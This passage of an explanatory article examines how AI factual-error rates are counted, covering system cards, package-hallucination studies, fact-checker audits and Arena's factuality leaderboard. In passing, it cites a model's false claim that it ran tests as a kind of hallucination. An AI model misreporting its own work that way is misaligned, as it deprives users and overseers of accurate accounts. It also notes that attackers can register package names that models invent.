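| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The models rank in the same order on both measures here. But in August, GPT-5 Thinking's error rates were 4.5% per claim and 4.8% per answer. Four months later, its claim-level rate had fallen to about a quarter of the August figure, while its answer-level rate had risen by half.

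A better model would be unlikely to produce that combination. If its answers still had 7.5 claims each, a 1.1% error rate would mean about eight wrong claims per 100 answers, and seven of those 100 answers had a major error. Almost every wrong claim would have to be major and the only one in its answer, the opposite of the pattern in August. More likely, the answers were longer, the grader split them into more claims, or it called more errors major. Whatever the cause, readers should compare models within one of these tests rather than track a model across them.

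By August 2026, OpenAI had moved to harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT update, covers three sets:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI calls "high stakes"

OpenAI chose the sets to provoke errors and warns that the rates do not reflect how often ordinary users encounter errors. It reports the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with at least one error of any severity. The old answer-level rates counted only answers with major errors. Counting errors of any severity makes the two new rates easier to compare with each other, but the new answer-level rates can't be compared with the old ones.

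GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets, so the two new models would seem almost equally accurate from the high-stakes result alone. OpenAI's launch announcement counted answers with at least one factual error, and reported that they were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna on financial, medical and legal prompts. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 50% to 16% and a fall from 5% to 1.6% would both appear as 68%.

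Shorter answers could account for some of the improvement. On HealthBench, a test that awards points for what a medical answer includes, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, 21% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. It describes no such adjustment for its hallucination rates, although length affects those too. If Sol's answers to the high-stakes prompts were also 21% shorter and contained independent errors at the same rate per character, the answer-level rate would fall by at most 21%, so length could explain only a minor part of the 68% reduction. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, Sol's answers were slightly longer than its predecessor's.

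OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations that users had flagged. It reports whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user complained about, but it gives no rate per claim. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), keep the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

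Testing whether a model repeats a known mistake is a useful addition, because a real user noticed the error and cared about it. But users cannot flag errors they do not notice, and those may be more dangerous. The selection could also favour newer models. If some of the flagged answers came from Sol, the test would include prompts chosen because Sol had failed on them, but none chosen because Astra had.

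Hard prompts also make the answer-level rate less sensitive to improvement. If a model gets 30% of its claims wrong and writes ten claims per answer, the independence formula predicts that 97% of answers contain an error. Halving the claim-level rate would lower the answer-level rate only to 80%. Counting claims therefore shows improvement sooner on prompts where nearly every answer has a mistake.

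### Refusals and invented software packages

Programmers often build on packages, which are ready-made software installed by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the malicious version. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models recommend nonexistent packages in Python and JavaScript. The study did not need experts to judge what was true, because a name either was or was not in the registry when the model wrote it. Reviewers' opinions therefore have little effect on the differences it found between counting methods.

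Churilov gave each model about 40,000 programming prompts and checked the package names against the live registries with two methods each, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Each mention of a package works like a claim, and each response to a prompt like an answer. The last column below removes refusals, which in this study include empty responses, from the published answer-level rate:

| Model | Refused | Invented, of all mentions | Responses with an invention | Same, without refusals |
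|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest error rate per mention and the lowest per response, partly because its refusals don't count toward the first rate but count as error-free responses in the second. When refusals are excluded, it falls from first place to third on the per-response rate.

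It still does better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in that last column, so refusals are not the whole explanation. The published counts imply that GPT-5.4-mini named about 0.7 packages per response when it did not refuse, compared with 1.1 for Sonnet. Naming fewer packages gave it fewer chances to invent one, just as GPT-4o's shorter answers gave it fewer chances than o3. (Many responses name no package, which is why the per-response rates here are lower than the per-mention rates.)

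The evidence for this reversal is much stronger than for the one between o3 and GPT-4o, because Sonnet's advantage per mention and GPT-5.4-mini's advantage per response are both statistically significant. GPT-5.4-mini ranks first per response, but its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 is not statistically significant. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its refusal rate may not be typical. If the model refused mainly the harder prompts, that would also improve its per-mention rate, even though that calculation excludes refusals.

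The mix of prompts also affects the overall rate. Half the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions, and a language model wrote the rest. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest per-mention rate of the five models on both sets of Stack Overflow questions (1.5% and 1.8%), but the highest or tied for highest on both machine-written sets (5.4% and 6.3%). Its overall rate of 5.02% implies that at least 70% of its package mentions came from the machine-written half. With the four sets weighted equally, its rate would be about 3.7% and it would rank third. Pooled claim-level rates give the most weight to the prompts that produce the most claims, which may not be the ones users care about.

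On SimpleQA, excluding declined questions from the error rate can reverse the order of two models. OpenAI found that its small gpt-5-thinking-nano answered 31% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 40% for the full gpt-5-thinking. But the small model declined 58% of the questions. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rate was 74% for the small model and 42% for the full model.

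### Splitting, padding and severity

Reviewers can divide the same text into few claims or many. Suppose two invented models each write ten sentences, and every wrong sentence contains exactly one wrong fact:

| Model | Facts per sentence | Wrong sentences | Rate by sentence | Rate by fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 20% | 4% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Model B looks twice as accurate as Model A when each sentence counts as a claim, but Model A looks more than twice as accurate as Model B when each fact does. The error rate per answer is the same with either method, because both answers contain an error. In practice, splitting answers into smaller claims can raise this rate slightly, because reviewers may notice small mistakes they would otherwise miss, or judge a fragment false when they see it without the surrounding sentence.

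Obvious true statements lower the claim-level error rate. If Model B added ten sentences such as "Diabetes affects blood sugar," its rate would fall from 10% to 5% even though the false sentence remained. The answer-level rate would stay the same. OpenAI partly guards against padding in another test from the GPT-5 card, which uses public sets of prompts that ask for biographies and detailed explanations. In that test, o3 lists only the factual claims relevant to the prompt, then checks them online in batches of ten. This excludes digressions but still counts obvious statements that are relevant. By this count, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, compared with 2.8 times fewer on ChatGPT conversations. The prompts and grading also differed, so the gap can't be attributed only to how answers were split into claims.

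Changing the counting rules doesn't always change the order of the models. Churilov at first counted some correct code as wrong because Python programmers often load a package under a different name from the one they install. For example, they write "import cv2" to load opencv-python. Correcting this and several smaller mistakes lowered every model's per-mention rate by about a fifth and left all five models in the same order. The mistakes affected the models fairly evenly, unlike refusal rates, which ranged from 1% to 32%.

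Severity weights let a serious error count for more than a trivial one. Take two more invented models that each make 1,000 claims:

| Model | Minor errors | Major errors | Unweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 5 | 6.5% |
| D | 20 | 15 | 3.5% |

Model D has about half as many errors as Model C but three times as many major ones. If a major error counts as 1 and a minor one as *w*, the totals are 5 + 60*w* for Model C and 15 + 20*w* for Model D. These are equal when *w* is 0.25, so Model D is better for anyone who considers four minor errors worse than one major error, and Model C is better if they are less serious.

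That weight depends on the consequences of the errors, so fact-checking alone can't determine it. For the invented answer about metformin, a doctor might give the false warning about low blood sugar a weight of 1 and the unsupported claim about breakfast a weight of 0.1. An editor who has to correct both sentences might weight them equally. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results, or at least report whether another reasonable choice would change the model ranking. Counting only answers with a major error avoids choosing a number, but it in effect sets *w* to zero and treats an answer with five major errors the same as an answer with one.

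### Which rate to use

The published rates answer different questions:

| Rate | Question |
|---|---|
| Wrong claims, as a share of all claims | How likely is a statement picked at random to be wrong? |
| Wrong claims per answer | How many corrections will an average answer need? |
| Answers with an error, as a share of answers given | If the model answers, how likely is it that something is wrong? |
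| Answers with an error, as a share of all prompts | If I ask a question, how likely am I to receive an error? |
| Answers with a major error, as a share of answers given | If the model answers, how likely is a serious mistake? |

A patient who reads one answer and acts on it should care most about the last of these. Even with a claim-level error rate of 1%, the patient could be harmed if the one wrong claim were the dose. A researcher who takes single facts from many answers would learn more from the claim-level rate, and a publisher who pays someone to fix every mistake would want the number of corrections per answer. GPT-4o needs slightly fewer corrections per answer than o3, even though its claim-level rate is slightly higher.

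Researchers can serve all these readers by publishing a row for each prompt that records whether the model refused, how many claims it made, how many had minor errors, and how many had major errors. Anyone could then calculate every rate in the table and see whether the models rank differently from one rate to another.

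## Experts auditing automatic fact-checkers

Most large error counts, including OpenAI's, come from automatic checkers, because experts can't read hundreds of thousands of claims. But checkers make mistakes, and those mistakes can favour one model over another. To measure their effect, experts must review both claims the checker flagged and claims it accepted.

### 606 flags in cardiology answers

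Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited a system that answers a question and then checks its own answer. They prepared 160 questions about four European guidelines, mostly about how to treat a particular patient. GPT-5.4, instructed not to hedge, answered from memory in six or seven sentences. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into atomic claims, compared each general medical claim with five guideline passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times.

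The checker refuted 606 claims on its first pass. Many were repeats, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct claims. They then compared these with the guidelines by hand:

| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claim contradicts the guideline (true hallucination) | 284 | 47% |
| Claim agrees with the guideline (checker error) | 235 | 39% |
| Claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
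| Claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A practising internist reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the researchers had classed as hallucinations, confirmed 59, and moved the other three to the "another source" group. The internist did not review the remaining 98 claims, so this step would have missed any real error that the researchers had dismissed as a false alarm. There may be some such errors, because GPT-5.4, acting as a second checker, agreed with the first checker on 113 of the 235 flags that the researchers had classed as checker errors. If all 113 were real errors, 66% of the flags would be right instead of 47%. However, the two models come from the same company and might misread a passage in the same way.

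Of the 59 confirmed errors, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted cut-off or dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain. Checkers may be less reliable at judging nearly correct claims than invented ones. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a model agreed with physicians more closely on counts of fabricated medical entities (kappa 0.75) than on counts of misapplied terms (kappa 0.42).

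Auditing only flagged claims can't show which errors the checker missed, so the internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts, and found five errors. One, which appeared in two answers, was a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample deliberately included all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, and three of the five errors were among them. After correcting for this oversampling, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The checker accepted 14,274 claims, so it probably missed about 450 errors, which is more than it caught.

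These figures suggest that the checker's sensitivity, the share of wrong claims it flags, is roughly 284 / (284 + 452), or 39%, though the uncertainty about missed errors allows anything from 23% to 75%. Its specificity, the share of correct claims it accepts, is about 98%. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by about 19 to 1, so the roughly 2% of correct claims that it wrongly flags make up half of all its flags.

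Masimov and colleagues warn that trusting the checker would overstate the number of detected hallucinations about twofold. This is true of detected errors, but the checker gets the overall error rate roughly right. It refuted 4.1% of the claims it either accepted or refuted, while the best estimate of the true rate is 4.9%. The rates are close because missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out, which might not happen for another model.

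False alarms also did direct harm, because the system rewrites every claim that the checker refutes. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

### What counts as support in a clinical note

A checker can also follow its instructions and still produce a misleading count. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at the company Augnito had a language model write medical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. They first told a checker to flag anything that nobody had directly stated. On average, it marked 35.2% of the claims in a note as hallucinations.

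The researchers then told the checker to accept paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably make. They also let it look up medical terms, diagnoses and drug names. The average fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. In one conversation, a man who takes ibuprofen every day describes a burning pain in his stomach:

| Claim | Basis in the conversation | Literal rule | Inference allowed |
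|---|---|---|---|
| Patient takes lisinopril | He names Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Flagged | Accepted |
| "Postprandial" pain | Pain "after I eat" | Flagged | Accepted |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen use and a father with ulcers | Flagged | Accepted |
| "Alert, in no acute distress" | Nobody says this | Flagged | Accepted |
| Consider referral if symptoms persist | Nobody says this | Flagged | Accepted |
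| Allergy to sulfonamides | He mentions only penicillin | Flagged | Flagged |

The first two flags under the literal rule are plainly mistakes. The diagnosis is a matter of judgement, since the doctor orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers but never names the disease. The next two claims are more doubtful, because a medical note should also record what happened. The study accepts "no acute distress" because the patient's vital signs are normal, but the published conversation doesn't mention vital signs. The doctor also didn't propose a referral, though it may be good medicine.

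The sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, which assumes a pack a day, but he says only that he smoked for about fifteen years. A lenient checker could easily accept the term as a translation into medical language, even though it adds a daily amount that nobody gave.

The almost fourfold drop, from 35% to 9%, suggests that the definition can strongly affect an error count, though the second checker could also look things up, which may explain part of the drop. The close match with human annotators is weaker evidence, because Vachhani and colleagues compare only average rates, and a checker and annotators can have similar rates while disagreeing about which claims are wrong.

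### How a checker can change the order of models

If an audit has measured a checker's sensitivity and specificity, a simple formula connects the error rate it reports with the true one:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

An automatic checker's error count includes the errors it catches and the correct claims it wrongly flags. If the checker does better than guessing and its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, it shrinks the measured gaps between models but keeps their order.

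The order can change when one model's style draws more false flags. Suppose two invented models each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the errors from both. Model A copies the wording of the guidelines, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of its correct claims. Model B uses everyday language and adds true details that the retrieved passages don't mention, and the checker wrongly flags 15%:

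| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Correct claims flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Observed error rate | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |

Model B appears much less accurate than Model A, although they are equally accurate. Even if Model B made no errors, the checker would still flag 15% of its claims and rank it below Model A.

Something similar happened with the 900 question–answer pairs in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Three small models answered the same 300 short questions, and one person labelled every answer. Several language models then labelled the answers under different instructions. The literal version told them to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support. The revised version told them to flag only contradictions and specific false details. The published counts give these shares of answers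 labelled as hallucinations:

| Source of the labels | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, literal | 57.3% | 67.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, revised | 34.7% | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4, literal | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, literal | 44.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, revised | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |

Under the literal instructions, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 37% of Gemma's correct answers and 80% of Mistral's. Mistral wrote longer answers, which can include more true details that a short reference lacks. Removing such details from a set of answers reduced the share of correct answers wrongly flagged from 53% to 23%. GPT-5-mini still ranked the three models correctly, but only because Mistral really was the least accurate; at the 80% rate, Mistral would have come last even if all its answers had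 been correct.

A more capable checker doesn't necessarily help. GPT-5.4 applied the literal rule so strictly that it flagged nearly everything, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to the human labels under the same instructions. Llama-3-8B made the opposite error, missing 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers under the revised instructions, which exactly reversed the model ranking based on human labels.

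Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that larger checkers reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one checker scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen and another scored it 11.5 points lower. Both checkers were far worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong order looked statistically secure, and a larger sample would have made it look more so.

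### Correcting the count

The formula can also run backwards to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model A this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%. The same calculation with Model B's own specificity also gives 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the checker's sensitivity and specificity. People have to label some of the answers to estimate those two figures.

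Reusing one model's sensitivity and specificity for another can make the corrected error rate less accurate than the raw one. If an evaluator applied Model A's figures to Model B, the corrected rate would be 22%, further from the truth than the raw 21.5%. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma was actually ahead of Qwen, but shared figures moved one checker's estimate for Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33 points behind. A different correction that used human labels for each model recovered the right order, though it made Gemma's lead too large. Shared figures can cause such large errors because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When a checker is barely better than guessing, that number is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies any mismatch between the shared figures and the model's own.

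### Errors that people miss

Human reviewers miss errors too, although their labels have so far served as the truth. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers review chatbot answers to patients' questions, section by section. GPT-5 then searched the same answers for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers separately adjudicated 834 sections, mostly ones where the first reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

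The first reviewers had unanimously found an error in only six sections. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct when measured against these unanimous labels, but 90% were correct when measured against either group's labels after adjudication. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors marked in the medical experts' final labels, while a single first reviewer found 21%.

This comparison favours GPT-5, because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. If neither the reviewers nor GPT-5 flagged an error, the section usually stayed in the data as correct. The adjudicators also read comments describing the suspected errors, which may have made them too ready to agree. The medical experts found errors in 71% of the adjudicated sections that GPT-5 had passed. Still, 35% of their initial judgements, made before they read any comments, reported a major error, so the first reviewers had clearly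 missed important mistakes.

The 90% is also hard to compare with the 47% in the cardiology audit because the tasks were different. GPT-5 is a stronger checker than GPT-4.1-mini, and a section with several claims is more likely to contain an error than a single claim. The cardiology researchers also judged each claim against particular guidelines, while Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators sometimes counted faulty citations and missing information as errors. Neither figure measures how often automatic flags are right in general.

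Specialists can miss errors in their own field. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level experts checked claims from long AI research reports. Some of these claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of the tests contained planted errors. The experts judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly on their own. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong checkers, they reached 90.9%.

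When an expert and a checker disagreed, the expert usually settled on the correct answer. Experts kept their answer 83% of the time when they were right and the checker was wrong, and switched 80% of the time when the reverse was true. Having a checker supply evidence and an expert decide may therefore produce a more accurate error count than using either alone.

Some studies find that models agree with a group of experts at least as well as one expert does. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models voted on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Their agreement with the majority of seven physicians had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29, so the models were probably no worse than one physician, but the study doesn't establish that they were better. The models only had to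 check whether facts were present, which is easier than judging whether a claim is false.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed annotators pairs of long answers, one of which had planted errors. When the annotators didn't call a tie, they picked the answer without planted errors 77% of the time. A GPT-4o checker with web search picked it about 81% of the time. The annotators were not experts, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a checker could replace a specialist.

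### When an automatic count can rank models

An automatic error count can be used to rank models if experts have audited the checker on answers from every model in the comparison, and its mistakes differ too little between models to explain the gaps in their counts. The experts should review random samples of both flagged and accepted claims, without seeing the checker's verdict or the model's name. They should also use the definition of an error that the ranking is meant to use. A checker that looks for support in a short reference can't rank models by truth, even if it works consistently, because the reference may omit true claims.

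A single agreement figure is not enough to judge an automatic fact-checker. The checker in *VeriFact* (2025) agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of atomic claims in AI-written patient summaries. But most of those claims were supported by the patient's records, so even a checker that missed many errors could have scored well. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and testing whether the checker performs differently on different models' output.

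An automatic checker can rank two nearly tied models in the wrong order even when a test finds no clear difference in how well it performs on each. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and neither checker performed clearly better on one model than on the other. Yet both checkers scored the less accurate model about four points higher.

Whether a checker ranks two models correctly depends partly on how much its false-flag rate differs between them. Suppose one model gets 8% of its claims wrong and another gets 5% wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the errors from both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the first model's correct claims and 4.5% of the second's, both will appear to have an error rate of about 8%. With a slightly larger difference in false-flag rates, the more accurate model would look worse.

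The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's test of ChatGPT conversations, in which o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same share of wrong claims and gpt-5-thinking had a much lower share. If the checker detected errors equally well in all three models' answers, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point in false flags could explain the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. The difference would have to be more than eight points to explain gpt-5-thinking's lead over o3. A difference that large seems unlikely between two models from the same company answering the same kind of prompt, but only an audit of each model's claims could rule it out.

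## Preference votes compared with factual accuracy

The largest comparison of people's votes with factual accuracy uses an automatic checker rather than experts. Arena, the voting platform formerly called Chatbot Arena, introduced it in 2026 because few voters check facts before choosing an answer. Smaller studies of doctors, researchers and the general public help explain why votes might not match accuracy, though none had specialists count the errors in the answers people voted on.

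### How Arena scores accuracy

Arena picks comparisons at random and has software split both answers into atomic claims. It keeps only claims that a web search could settle, such as one about the US president's age but not one about whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents with web search then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims with verified labels so that, for example, about 80% of the claims rated 0.8 should be true.

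Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a help page last updated in July, defines a factual claim as one that credible internet sources show to be true. This definition doesn't cover some hallucinations, such as a model's false claim that it ran tests. The page gives the Eiffel Tower being 330 metres tall as an example of a false claim, but this has been true since the tower gained a new antenna in 2022. A checker that relied on an old web page could make the same mistake.

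Arena checked over 2 million claims in two parts of the platform. Models answer general prompts in Text Arena, and they search the web before answering in Search Arena:

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Comparisons with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
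| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

Models in Search Arena make slightly fewer errors per claim than models in Text Arena, but their answers contain about twice as many claims. An average Search Arena answer has about 1.1 claims judged false, compared with 0.65 in Text Arena. The prompts also differ, because the platform uses Search Arena for questions that seem to need the web.

To compare two answers, Arena averages the truth probabilities of the claims in each. If the averages are *m_A* and *m_B*, the factual result for answer A is

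1 / (1 + e^(−(m_A − m_B) / T))

This is 0.5 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Arena sets the constant *T* so that these results vary as much as people's votes do.

The score is an average over claims, so an answer with 18 true claims and two false ones scores lower than an answer with a single true claim, even though the first gives the reader far more correct information. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" and says that people would prefer the second kind of answer only when the stakes are extremely high. The average also ignores severity, so a wrong drug dose lowers a model's score no more than a wrong publication date.

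Some answers make no checkable claims, often because the model declined to answer. Arena handles these cases as follows:

| Checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| In both answers | The answer with the higher average does better |
| In one answer, true on the whole | Tie |
| In one answer, false on the whole | The answer with the claims loses |
| In neither answer | Comparison left out of the factual part |

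A model that always declined to answer would therefore never lose a factual contest. Arena relies on the votes to penalize such a model, since people rarely choose an answer that contains no information.

### Combining facts with votes

Arena fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to the votes and the factual results together. It chooses the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to votes + w × misfit to factual results

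plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The weight *w* is 0 for a ranking by votes alone and 1 for a ranking by facts alone. The default is 25%, though users have to switch the factuality ranking on.

With only two models, the combined score corresponds to a win rate of 0.75 times a model's share of the votes plus 0.25 times its share of the factual results. This ignores the small penalty and assumes each misfit is an average over its own comparisons. A model that wins 60% of the votes stays ahead unless its factual share is below 20%. If it wins only 52% of the votes, it falls behind when its factual share is below 44%.

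Arena says this weight makes it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to top the leaderboard. That is plausible if the leading models are nearly tied on votes, because a modest factual disadvantage then decides the order. But a model with a large lead in votes could still come first despite a mediocre factual record.

### Which models rise and fall

As the weight on facts grows, most of the models that voters like best lose points. Arena reports these patterns for models available in mid-2026:

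| Models | Change as the factual weight grows |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok | Rise or stay level |
| Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini | Fall or stay level |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 | Fall heavily |
| Most open models | Fall |

Newer models were not always more accurate. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, and Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4. Voters preferred the newer models from nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models became steadily more factual.

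Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, and called the two "largely orthogonal", or nearly unrelated. This partly explains the fall of the top models. When two measures are weakly related, the leaders on one are usually closer to average on the other. Their fall doesn't show that pleasing voters makes a model less accurate.

The weak correlation also doesn't show that voters ignore facts, because the preference scores include votes on prompts that have little to do with facts. In about a quarter of the Text Arena comparisons, neither answer contained a checkable claim. Arena already has the data for a more direct test, which would use only pairs of answers that differ clearly in accuracy and measure how often people voted for the more accurate one.

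Mistakes by the checker would also weaken the correlation. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also scored Arena conversations automatically, and its accuracy scores correlated at 0.66 with an index of benchmark results.

The ranking of individual companies is less certain, because no expert labelled the 2 million claims. Arena calibrated its checker on annotations that it describes as high-quality and verified, but it doesn't say who made them or how the checker performs on each model. Calibration makes the estimates right on average, but the checker could still wrongly flag more claims from some models than from others, as the checkers described earlier did.

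Comparisons between subjects need the same caution. Accuracy was highest in mathematics, reasonably high in software, medicine and science, and lowest in legal and government tasks, although the differences were slight. Models may well make more mistakes about law, as the high error rates of the legal research tools suggest. But laws vary by place and change over time, so the checker could also misjudge an answer by relying on a page about the wrong state or an old version of a rule.

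### What clinicians vote for

If the public overlooks errors, specialists voting on questions in their own field should do better. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, describe a voting platform for clinicians, most of whom proved that they were licensed in the United States. They typed in their own questions and voted in the same way as visitors to Chatbot Arena. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 votes on 12 models. These are the ratings of the ten models in the published table:

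| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093 to 1173 |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074 to 1138 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 1021 | 983 to 1064 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959 to 1056 |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955 to 1040 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939 to 1041 |
| o1 | 981 | 934 to 1033 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 952 | 899 to 1008 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812 to 921 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541 to 943 |

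The ratings separate a leading pair from a middle group, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet further down, but they don't establish the order within the pair or the middle group. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 25-point lead over GPT-4o means it would win about 54% of their contests. GPT-4o's lead over Perplexity Sonar is the only statistically significant gap between adjacent models, and only barely (p = 0.047).

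Even the top of the ranking is uncertain. Wu and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro second in their summary but omit it from the table, apparently because it had too few votes. They also write that it moves into first place after an adjustment for length and formatting, but their table of adjusted ratings omits it and lists GPT-4o first.

Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. One clinician rejected an answer for inventing a structure in a microscope image of brain tissue, and another noticed that a reference did not exist. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians mentioned detail and clear presentation more often than accuracy.

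Clinicians may care just as much about accuracy even when they give other reasons for preferring an answer. People explain a choice by what differs between the options, so a doctor who reads two correct answers will naturally mention that one is more detailed. The reasons would be more informative if experts had also checked the answers for errors, because researchers could then see what clinicians said when only one answer was correct. Clinicians who gave a reason may also differ from those who didn't.

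Many of the votes were probably too quick to involve a careful check. Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, or roughly 1,300 words in total, which would take a fast reader about four minutes. Some clinicians may have read while the models were still generating the answers, and a few spent much longer, which raised the average to 2.5 minutes. Still, a typical vote seems to reflect a skim by someone who knows the subject, which is less thorough than the specialists' error reviews in earlier sections.

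### Do experts weigh accuracy more than the public?

Wu and colleagues didn't have ordinary users judge the same answers, so MedArena can't show whether clinicians weigh accuracy differently. Two platforms that cite sources in their answers allow a rough comparison.

The public votes in Search Arena. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from its first seven weeks, in spring 2025. Researchers vote in SciArena, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, set up for questions about scientific literature. Their initial panel consisted of 102 researchers who had each written at least two peer-reviewed papers and attended an hour of training. Both teams added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tended to win:

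| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |

Members of the public favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, and citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect on their votes. Researchers who voted favoured citations that supported the claim and penalised those that didn't. This is the best available sign that expert voters judge more than an answer's appearance.

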